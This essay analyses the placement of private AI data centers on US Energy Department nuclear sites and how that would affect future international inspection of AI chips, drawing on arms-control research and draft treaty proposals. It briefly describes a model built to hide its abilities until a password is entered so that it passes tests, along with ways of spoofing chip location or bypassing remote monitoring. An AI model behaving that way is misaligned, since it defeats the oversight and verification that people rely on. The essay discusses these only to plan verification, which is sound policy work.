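# AI computing on restricted US nuclear sites and future international inspection

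## AI data centers on US nuclear sites and the prospect of inspection

The US Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear warheads and oversees its national laboratories. Since 2025 it has been offering land at some of its sites to private companies that want to build very large AI data centers. Some of these sites hold classified nuclear work today, and others are guarded because they once did. Placing AI compute (the specialized chips that train and run large AI models, and the buildings that house them) on these sites can be called restricted siting.

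The department's reasons for the plan were domestic and did not include arms control. But several researchers and a scientific panel at the United Nations have proposed that governments should eventually be able to check each other's claims about advanced AI, and most ways of checking start with the chips. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and might need to inspect them in person. The United States already admits international nuclear inspectors to civil facilities while keeping them away from weapons work. A data center on the grounds of a weapons site does not fit neatly into either category.

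### How the department came to offer its land

On April 3, 2025, the Department of Energy named 16 sites that might suit AI data centers and asked industry what it would want from them. The department owned or managed all of them, and each had land to spare, but they differed in how secret their work was. The list in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) includes the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, and the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia. It also includes Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, where most research is open.

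The sites' main attraction was power. AI data centers use as much electricity as towns, and new grid connections are slow to arrive. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), the sites had energy infrastructure in place, and the department could speed up permits for new generation, including nuclear reactors. It wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and the first data centers to run by the end of 2027. In its request for information, the department briefly lists "secure locations" as another advantage, between power supply and the chance to work with its scientists. Elsewhere in the request, it asks companies what difficulties they foresee with physical protection and cybersecurity.

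Under the proposal, a company would take a long-term ground lease or an easement, and the terms could require it to pay for construction, operation and any grid upgrades. A data center built this way would be a private business on public land, not a government computing facility, even if one were nearby.

On July 24, 2025, the US Department of Energy (DOE) chose four sites for AI data centers, according to Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025). A day earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centers, which it defined as projects needing more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. Idaho National Laboratory is the country's main center for reactor research. The Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb and still makes uranium parts for warheads. The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant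 in Kentucky is a former enrichment plant, now under cleanup. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium during the Cold War and still handles tritium for the weapons stockpile. Developers were chosen in 2026.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has compared the effort to the wartime bomb program more than once. When the Department of Energy announced the four sites, he said the leases would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project". The phrase is only a slogan about scale and rivalry and does not make any of the work classified, but a foreign government deciding what to believe about these data centers could reasonably take note of it.

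### Declarations, inspections and why chips matter

Arms control agreements that check compliance usually do so in two steps. First, a state submits a declaration, a formal report of what it has and where. Foreign or international inspectors then carry out on-site inspections to check the declaration or investigate a suspected omission. Each step is weak without the other, because an unchecked declaration is only a claim and inspectors need a declaration to compare with what they find.

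The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of this kind of inspection. Its safeguards are meant to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Each state sends the agency accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check them by counting fuel assemblies and weighing and sampling material. They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. If the figures disagree, the agency asks the state to explain. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States has no such duty, but since 1980 it has let the agency choose facilities to inspect from an eligible list, under a voluntary offer that excludes activities of direct national security significance.

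AI has no counterpart to the IAEA and no treaty for such an agency to verify. There are only proposals, which largely agree on inspecting hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN but do not speak for it, attributes this to the difficulty of inspecting AI models themselves, which are the potential source of danger. Methods for reading a model's inner workings cannot prove much about it to an outsider, and even its developer cannot verify many of its properties directly.

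Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which can be copied, because chips are physical objects that a government can count, track and withhold. Advanced AI needs many of them, and the computing used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large clusters that draw a lot of power, so a big installation is hard to hide. Supply is also concentrated in a few companies, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. An agreement based on compute could therefore include declarations of how many chips a country has, how much energy they use, where they are and what they are used for.

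The comparison between AI chips and uranium is useful up to a point. An inspector with a detector can distinguish uranium enriched for a power station from uranium enriched for a bomb, but chips have no comparable physical difference that shows their use. The same rack can train a new model one day, answer customers' questions the next and run a military simulation the day after, and it will look the same throughout. Inspectors can therefore count the chips in a hall to determine how much computing could be done there, but not what the chips were actually used for.

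The advisory board acknowledges that a developer could avoid checks at home by renting computing capacity abroad. Expert estimates for building verification into the hardware, in a form that rival states would trust, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board also describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, which it thinks is sharpest where basic facts such as a data center's location or capacity could reveal something strategic. This concern applies strongly to a data center at a weapons site. But the board also says that developers' reports on themselves cannot replace outside checks, and if it is right on both points, states would find it hardest to allow inspection at the sites where they most wanted it.

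### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The two countries with the most advanced AI are the obvious parties to any agreement. At present they are talking, though not about inspection.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, two years after the last official talks on the subject (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xi's state visit to Washington in September made this plan slightly more definite. China's official list of eight outcomes has one item on AI, which sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two sides to communicate about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The White House fact sheet describes much the same commitment but uses the administration's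 preferred term, "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Neither version provides for declarations of compute or visits to data centers.

An incident channel is limited because it carries only what one government decides to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the diplomacy, described a somewhat fuller agenda in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.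 That comes closer to verification than anything else on the public agenda, but it would not give either side a right to check that the other had tested its models.

Trump and Xi met again in mid-November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had nonetheless agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

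Even if the two presidents explained their understanding and put it in writing, it would not obviously lead to inspections of data centers. The understanding concerns who gives the order for a major military operation, and counting chips in Tennessee would not show that. Compute inspection would therefore do little to check the part of AI policy on which the presidents have come closest to agreeing.

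Going further faces open resistance in Washington. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Kratsios had also spoken for the siting program when the department launched it, promising to "unleash Federal resources" for AI. The next chance to change course is Trump and Xi's fourth meeting this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed inspections for that meeting.

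An AI agreement with inspectors is therefore hypothetical and may stay so, but the data centers are real. A long ground lease can outlast several presidencies, so a later administration that wanted an agreement would have to work with the buildings, fences and contracts it inherited.

### What "behind secrecy" can mean

Describing a data center on a nuclear weapons site as "behind secrecy" combines three things that can exist separately and need different remedies.

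An international agreement might require each country to declare every data center above a certain size and admit inspectors to it. A legal exemption could still block inspectors if it let a country withhold whatever it considers vital to its national security, much as the American voluntary offer does for nuclear facilities. AI compute covered by such a clause is exempt compute, which the country does not have to declare or show to anyone. The reach of the exemption depends on whether the clause covers places or activities. If it exempts places, a commercial data center could escape inspection just because it is on a nuclear weapons site. If it exempts activities, that data center would remain open to inspection, but a military computing center in a suburban office park would not.

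Physical barriers such as fences, armed guards, badge rules and classified areas (where entry requires a clearance or an escort) can delay even inspectors who have a legal right to be there, or restrict their route. The effect depends more on where the data center sits within a site than on which site it is. The reservations are large, and a leased plot might lie deep inside the guarded perimeter or beside a public road well outside it. The Department of Energy told prospective bidders that it aimed to describe "site access restrictions" in any later solicitation, so it expected these to vary from place to place.

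Secrecy about the work done on the chips is another obstacle. An inspector with the legal right to enter and unhindered access could count every rack and still learn nothing about what the machines had been computing. The owner may be protecting a customer's data or a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that a rival could steal and run. A government might be protecting classified work. Because this secrecy is tied to the work rather than the site, it would hinder an inspector at a commercial data center in Virginia as much as one at Savannah River.

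Restricted siting affects physical access, legal exemptions and the secrecy of the work in different ways. The effect on physical access is the plainest, because guards control entry to the site. Siting creates a legal exemption only if somebody writes one based on location or interprets an existing one that way. It affects secrecy indirectly, depending on whether the site's other occupants become customers of the data center. They could, since the request for information asked companies which of the department's data would help them train new models and whether they might share computing resources with its researchers. But the department was only asking about interest, and a company could use the land and power without doing any classified work.

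Suppose an agreement requires a country to declare a given set of chips and let inspectors check them. Would the law, site access rules or the secrecy of the work create obstacles on restricted land that the chips would not face on ordinary commercial land? If so, would those obstacles be enough to defeat the declaration or the inspection?

Few authors have directly addressed how putting AI data centers on restricted US nuclear sites would affect future international inspection, but work on related problems supports three answers. The first is that using restricted sites would obstruct inspection, because it gives a government both the grounds and the means to refuse. The second is that inspection can be arranged even at secret sites if the two sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may see and how. The third is that location matters little, because a government that wants to keep its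 AI compute out of an agreement can do so wherever the chips are.

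## The case that restricted siting would obstruct inspection

About four months before the Department of Energy offered its land to developers, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advised governments to avoid this kind of arrangement. Their paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogues tools that rival states could use to check each other's claims about AI. Under the heading "No colocation with sensitive military facilities", they warn that physical inspections, and compute tracking in general, may be much harder if AI data centers are part of military installations, because sensitive information is more likely to leak. They rate the feasibility of keeping the two apart as high and give a timescale of one to two years.

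Scher and Thiergart assume throughout that the major powers badly want an agreement, so their "high" rating means feasible for governments that have already decided to cooperate. The rating also applies more easily to a data center that has not been built than to one already running on a weapons site.

A companion entry with the same rating advises against mixing AI chips with other computers in one data center. Inspectors might, for example, try to infer what the chips are doing from the power a building draws, and other machines that use a lot of power would distort that measurement. If a tenant shared a hall with the Energy Department's own researchers, inspectors would be working near secrets and could not interpret their measurements.

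A large group led from Oxford gave similar advice the following year and explained it more fully. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that an inspector would learn little of value by walking past a rack of AI chips, but could learn much more by walking past advanced weapons or cutting-edge industrial equipment. On this view, the difficulty comes from what is near the data center. They accept that some proximity may be inevitable, but consider separation one of the most straightforward ways to make AI hardware easier to inspect. They cite Scher and Thiergart for this, so the two reports are not fully independent.

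American policy has since moved the other way, at the Department of Energy and elsewhere. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease spare land on its bases for AI data centers, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. Scher and Thiergart's warning applies more directly to those bases than to a field at a former enrichment plant.

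Losing physical access would matter less if chips could reliably report their own location. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions of such chips were at least two years away. The main difficulty is that each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they wrote their work, published a *Summary* of it in 2026 that still lists better tamper-proofing as a requirement. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, but only if the host let them in.

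### How a nearby secret could sink an agreement

Neither report explains in detail how secrets next door would lead to a failed agreement. Drawing on wider work on arms control, the argument can run as follows:

1. Foreign inspectors who come near secrets are a counterintelligence risk.
2. The risk gives security officials a say, and perhaps a veto, over whether inspectors may enter.
3. The officials narrow the access on offer or claim an exemption for the site.
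4. The rival state cannot tell whether they are protecting an unrelated secret or hiding a violation.
5. The rival therefore refuses the agreement or demands the same exemption for itself.

The theory behind this case comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), which models a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and another that wants to be sure it has not. The probability that monitoring would detect a violation, *p*, must reach some minimum, *L*, or cheating would be worth the risk. But the openness that raises *p* can also reveal militarily useful information to the monitoring state. If *p* exceeds some maximum, *U*, that state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. When spying from outside cannot raise *p* to *L*, the two sides can reach an agreement with inspections only if *L* ≤ *U*.

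In the model, the two sides could always find a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. The prospects for a deal therefore depend on how much else inspectors would learn. Coe and Vaynman expect this to depend on which other secrets are "colocated" with what is being inspected, and they single out weapons factories and military bases as risky places. In the model's terms, restricted siting lowers *U*. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be more intrusive when a restricted item closely resembles a permitted one, as would be the case with AI chips.

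Ownership also matters. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to harm a state more if its military owns and runs the relevant sites than if they belong to civilian firms. A government that nationalized its leading AI projects, or ran them in secret, would move closer to the military case. The Department of Energy's leases, which put private businesses on public land, fall between the two.

Inspections can be used as cover for spying. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the international teams searching Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A security officer at Oak Ridge could reasonably wonder who else a visiting inspector worked for. But how much an inspector could learn while visiting a data center depends on how far it is from the classified work and what the inspector would pass on the way.

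Officials may also object to having inspectors near secret technology, even when they can't name a specific risk. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects this with AI chips but notes that governments managed the same worry over nuclear technology. They accepted cameras and inspectors close to secret centrifuge designs, with many precautions. Washington and Moscow also let each other's inspectors stand near missiles and warheads of secret design.

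### Who could keep inspectors out

US law already gives the energy secretary something close to a veto over nuclear inspections at weapons laboratories and plants. Under the U.S. Code's *10 USC 6221* (2025), the secretary may not allow an IAEA inspection at these sites before certifying to Congress that it will reveal no Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. The rule is specific to the IAEA and would not automatically apply to a new AI inspectorate, but lawmakers might ask for a similar one.

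A more directly relevant law, *10 U.S.C. § 6222*, bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from non-public areas that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads. The ban covers weapons laboratories, weapons production plants and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. The energy secretary can waive it for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that admitting the person serves national security and will reveal nothing classified. These conditions would make it hard to honor a treaty that promised inspections at a few days' notice.

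The ban might not apply to a private data center. The law lets the secretary admit anyone to a facility, or part of one, that is not directly associated with the weapons agency's mission or funded to perform it. A company selling ordinary computing from leased land would seem to qualify, though its case would be weaker if the weapons program became a customer. The law also exempts IAEA inspections and exchanges under treaties on nonproliferation, counterproliferation and counterterrorism. The IAEA exception would not cover a separate AI inspectorate, and lawyers could dispute whether an AI treaty fit any of the three treaty categories.

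The legal veto is therefore well established for weapons laboratories and plants. Whether it would apply to a particular data center depends on who the tenant's customers are and whether inspectors would have to cross a restricted area to reach it.

Political leaders can also overrule security officials. In the 1980s the Soviet military resisted inspections under what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet political leaders overruled the military after concluding that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. A determined leader in Washington could also overrule security officials, though changing a statute would require Congress to act too.

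There is better evidence that secrecy leads governments to offer less access. In the first round of talks on the same treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later realized they could not accept their own proposal because it would have exposed their stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet inspectors. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, which both sides found sufficient.

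An exemption would restrict inspectors more than narrowed access would, and the United States already has one in law for nuclear inspections. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain information* bars any "current or former" Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance from being declared or inspected under the Additional Protocol, the agreement that widened IAEA access. American negotiators could ask for similar wording in an AI agreement, and the word "former" could then exempt places like Paducah.

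Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could start by letting each state exempt a limited number of sites or computing jobs from inspection, and then tighten the limit over time. Other states could also use the number and size of the exemptions to estimate, for example, roughly what share of a country's compute was doing military work. The harm from an exemption would depend largely on how many chips the exempt halls could hold.

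### When caution looks like cheating

Iran and North Korea have also refused inspectors, but Iraq is an especially useful case because the world later learned what it had been protecting. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. That office had also concealed Iraq's weapons programs, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how Saddam's guards worked. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time.

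Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam Hussein might just be afraid for his regime. After the 2003 invasion, it became clear that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

A similar confusion could arise at a data center beside a warhead plant. If guards turned inspectors back at the gate, the inspectors could not tell whether the guards were protecting uranium parts or hiding an undeclared training run. Iraq is an imperfect parallel because it had recently deceived inspectors and few governments trusted it, but China would have its own reasons to suspect the United States.

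A rival denied entry to a restricted site could still gather intelligence from outside. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), such intelligence can detect large AI facilities and unusual patterns in energy use, chip imports and payments, but it is much weaker against software violations and deliberate concealment. Satellite images could therefore show that there was a very large data center at Savannah River, but not which model the chips were training. That might be enough if the agreement limited only the number and size of data centers. If it limited what the chips did, the rival could not tell from outside whether the United States was complying.

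Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Fear of spying leads each side to restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Security agencies and other domestic groups whose consent the government needs then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make everyone more afraid of spying. Better AI tools could speed up the cycle, because software that spots a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking data.

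The cycle remains a plausible prediction because no AI agreement exists on which to test it. It also does not depend on siting, since Daley is concerned about clusters that mix commercial and secret work, wherever they are located. A nearby weapons site would add another reason for fear at the start of the cycle.

Past negotiations suggest that the last step of the argument, in which the rival walks away, is overstated. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections before it would limit armies and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had in stock, and the talks produced no limits on either. But the same powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 also ended in a partial agreement. Daley recalls that Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year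 while Washington wanted seven, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

In these cases, governments that could not agree on inspection still limited what they could verify without it. An AI agreement might likewise cover commercial data centers and exclude those on weapons sites, with China claiming a matching exception. Such an agreement could still be worth having if the excluded sites held a small share of each country's chips, but it would be worth much less if companies had put their largest data centers there.

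### Why secrecy may harden with time

Another argument is that a company that expects no foreign visitors to its data center on a restricted site may settle into practices that make later inspection harder. It may put the entrance behind an existing guarded gate, hire staff with security clearances, and sign government customers whose contracts forbid outsiders. Each decision makes sense by itself, but a later administration that wanted to admit inspectors would have to undo them. The longer it waited, the more contracts and routines it would have to change, and the more people would have a stake in keeping inspectors out.

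This is an inference about organizational behavior that nobody can yet observe in the new data centers. The nearest evidence comes from the weapons laboratories, where the rules for foreign visitors have become stricter. Under *50 U.S.C. § 2652* (2018), a citizen of a country on the Energy Department's sensitive list could enter non-public areas after a background review. Ambrose (2024) reported that by December 2024 Congress was preparing to bar citizens of four of those countries unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. The ban took effect in April 2025.

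The Biden White House had objected to an earlier version of the ban. According to the American Institute of Physics, it argued that existing screening already protected secrets and that the change would "severely limit" work with Chinese and Russian experts on stopping the spread of weapons. Congress went ahead anyway, even though the ban would limit the kind of contact that helps make arms control possible. This supports the idea that access rules tend to tighten at laboratories that design weapons, but it may not apply to commercial tenants, which have customers to please and might resist restrictions that a laboratory director would accept.

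Some parts of a data center are also easier to change than others. Scher and Thiergart estimate that newly made chips would take more than a year to replace existing ones as a large share of all AI compute. That is slow if an agreement is urgent, but fast compared with a long ground lease. An agreement could require each new generation of chips to have better verification features, even if the gate, staff and customer contracts stayed the same. The argument from habit is therefore stronger for site layout and customer commitments than for the machines.

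## The case that inspection can be arranged, and the case that siting decides little

Governments that expect trouble inspecting secret sites can write rules for them in advance. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 advice to keep AI chips away from military facilities, helped draft such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty is far stricter than anything the two governments have discussed, but much of its system for declaring and checking chips could serve a milder agreement. One provision covers places where foreign inspectors are unwelcome.

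### A lighter rule for sensitive facilities

The scheme starts with each country declaring its covered chip clusters. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to bring its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A large data center could stay where it was, under its private owner.

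The number 16 is based partly on how long a small cluster would need to break the rules. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of AI training, and monitor runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. At the same speed per chip, a hall with 100,000 H100s could reach the ban threshold in under three hours. Occasional visits could easily miss a run that short, and the draft requires continuous verification instead.

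Verifiers could combine on-site inspectors with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator would also declare what its chips had been doing, and the coalition's technical body could have some of that work rerun. For example, if an operator declared that a cluster had spent the night answering questions with an old model, verifiers could repeat the job with the same model and inputs and check whether the results matched the declaration. If the technical body decided its methods could not rule out banned work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and verifiers would keep checking that they stayed off.

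At a sensitive facility, the technical body could rely more on automated methods, give foreign inspectors less physical access and tighten security during their visits. Scher and colleagues expect that some militaries and intelligence agencies would prefer no monitoring, and they hope these accommodations would make the agreement easier to accept. Verifiers would still have to establish that the chips at every such facility were not doing dangerous AI work.

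A commercial data center on a weapons site is hard to classify under the rule. The technical body would weigh how likely a cluster's owner was to use it for AI and how sensitive the cluster was for national security. Scher and colleagues say light monitoring might be enough for some clusters, such as military computers that have nothing to do with AI. They expect large data centers that have trained leading models to need more monitoring than others. There might be a case for either level of monitoring at a hall of AI chips at Savannah River, because the chips would suit exactly the work that the agreement restricts, but the facilities around it are secret. The draft leaves such cases to the technical body, and either Washington or Beijing could veto its decision.

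Current technology also limits what the rule could allow. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so for now verifiers would need to be on site continuously or have the chips turned off. In late 2025 they thought secure monitoring built into chips was two to five years away. Until then, a sensitive data center that turned verifiers away might have to stop running. Training new models there would be harder still, because American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to give written approval for every run above the lower threshold. The lighter rule for sensitive facilities does not clearly lift that requirement.

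Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring equipment outside the chips, such as devices on network connections, which they think a focused effort might produce in several months. But they also show why it is risky to rely on a single kind of check. If a cheat has a probability *p*₁ of beating one check and *p*₂ of beating another, and the two are independent, the probability of beating both is *p*₁ × *p*₂. With their example values of 20 percent and 5 percent, that is 1 percent. If the instruments were the 20 percent check and the inspectors the 5 percent one, a site that kept its instruments but lost its inspectors would raise the chance of cheating going undetected from 1 percent to 20 percent. These values are invented, but cheating would be harder to detect wherever automated methods replaced visits without becoming more reliable.

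Perhaps the most serious objection to tailored access is that it rewards governments for calling their facilities sensitive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if countries saw them as unfair. China could reasonably ask why American data centers near warhead plants received fewer visits, and it would probably want the same treatment for some of its own. The veto is a partial safeguard, since either government could block a lighter regime it thought the other was abusing. But because of that veto, American security officials could not count on the lighter regime that had persuaded them to accept the agreement.

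### What a government landlord could offer

Government ownership may give restricted sites one advantage over ordinary commercial land. A treaty binds the United States, which must then make private companies comply. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, that took an act of Congress in 1998 and regulations from the Commerce Department, and an unwilling owner may still go to court. On its own land, the Department of Energy could make access for inspectors a condition of the lease, so a company would agree to it before building. This is an inference from how treaties and leases work, and it assumes the department wants inspections.

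Private ownership is also less of an obstacle to inspection than it may seem. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and that meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Companies have accepted permanent inspectors when the law made it a condition of doing business. But those inspectors are American officials, and a Chinese inspector would be harder to accept, whether the plant was private or public.

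The federal government's own security rules reduce its advantage as landlord. Under the draft, a government would have 24 hours to open a site after the coalition called a challenge inspection, which is a visit to investigate a suspected violation. But unless Congress had changed the statute, a Chinese inspector whose route crossed weapons program land at Oak Ridge would need a waiver from the energy secretary, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress. An inspector going to a commercial data center in northern Virginia would not need that waiver.

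Some of the delay might be avoidable. Scher and colleagues want the technical body and member governments to keep lists of inspectors for challenge inspections, and both the requesting and inspected countries would have to approve the team. If the statute allows standing approvals, the secretary could certify the people on the American list before any dispute arose. Moving the data center's entrance outside the restricted area would be simpler, because inspectors might then not need a waiver.

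The host country would still keep considerable control. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would also receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Continuous monitoring of declared clusters would not depend on council votes, so a landlord's promise in a lease to allow monitoring would be more valuable than a promise to allow challenge inspections.

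Inspectors would be allowed to pass on only what was relevant to the agreement, but the technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received. If an inspector's report or a camera recording included something secret from next door, the technical body could not withhold it from Beijing. The host would therefore have to keep its secrets from being recorded by choosing the inspectors' route and where the cameras pointed. A government landlord has more secrets to protect than a private owner does, but it may be better placed to protect them because it controls more of the surrounding land.

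### Obstacles that exist wherever the chips are

Several findings by Harack and colleagues support the view that location is a side issue, though they do not take that position themselves. They examined five families of AI agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint project, while detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to verify. These ratings depend mainly on equipment that nobody has yet installed at scale and on whether governments want to install it, and they do not take land ownership into account.

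Governments have shown little sign of wanting to arrange inspection. Harack and colleagues expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable without political will, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

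However, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also describes a July 2026 appeal in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

A data center's location matters little if neither government wants inspections, but it can also affect whether they want them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states reject agreements they would otherwise want when inspectors would learn too much, so secrets near a data center could be one reason governments don't want inspections. A crisis could also change leaders' minds much faster than anyone could move a data center off a restricted site.

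Inspecting a declared data center cannot rule out undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues note that a country can easily prove that something exists but has great difficulty proving that something does not. It could show inspectors every hall on its list without proving that there are no others. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The Energy Department's projects are easy to find because the department announced the sites itself and wants very large facilities there, so a government that planned to cheat would have better places to hide its chips.

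Still, a hall closed to inspectors could make hidden halls harder to find. A country has a limited number of chips, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer could be doing secret work elsewhere. If inspectors could not enter a large hall at Paducah, they would not know how many chips were still inside or whether the owner had moved some to an undeclared site. In this respect, a large declared hall that inspectors cannot check may be worse than a small secret one.

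The secrecy of model weights and code poses the same problem at every commercial site. Harack and colleagues think a developer's algorithm code may be the most sensitive thing it would have to declare, because it contains so many of the developer's discoveries. Verifiers have a good reason to examine this code, since a developer could write it to make a banned model hide most of its abilities until a user entered a password, and the model would then pass its tests. But an inspector who read the code to check for this would also learn the developer's discoveries and could not forget them.

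Cryptography may offer a way around this. An article in Lawfare describes privacy-preserving computation, in which a country runs an agreed program on its private data and gives its rival only the result, with proof that it ran the correct program on the correct data. Harack and colleagues propose that both countries build and secure a neutral data center for such checks. The hall doing the ordinary work would issue cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix what a file contains without revealing it. The neutral center would later receive the files, confirm that they matched the strings, run the tests and delete the files, without either side's staff seeing the other's secrets.

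This would move the most delicate checks away from the hall, so the hall's location would matter somewhat less. But the method first needs physical access. Harack and colleagues assume that both countries have inspected the hardware in the hall and then monitor it continuously, because a capable government with free access to a machine may be able to subvert it. If guards kept the rival's engineers out, the rival would have little reason to trust the strings. The code may be equally secret in Virginia and at Oak Ridge, but the equipment that would protect it during verification might be much easier to install in Virginia.

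Harack and colleagues also sketch a way to verify chips whose location stays secret. Both countries would inspect a small data center inside a shipping container, seal it and fit it with sensors. The owner could then take it anywhere, as long as it stayed in contact, and might have to bring it back for another inspection if contact failed. If this worked, a weapons site would be as suitable as any other location. But Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. Repairs could mean another trip to the inspection facility, and a rival might locate a container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse and timing the response of its sensors. The idea suits small units that a military wants to hide, but it would not help much with a fixed building that draws more than 100 megawatts.

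Researchers from the United States, China and Europe are still working on more basic questions than siting. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, dated November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Someone who thinks siting is a minor issue could point out how much has to be settled first. But until the methods are settled, nobody can say how much physical access they will need, so it is also too early to dismiss restrictions on site access.

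### Whether states would exempt military AI anyway

Governments may exempt military AI from any agreement, wherever the chips are. If the exemption covered only military AI, where the chips are located would not affect what inspectors could check.

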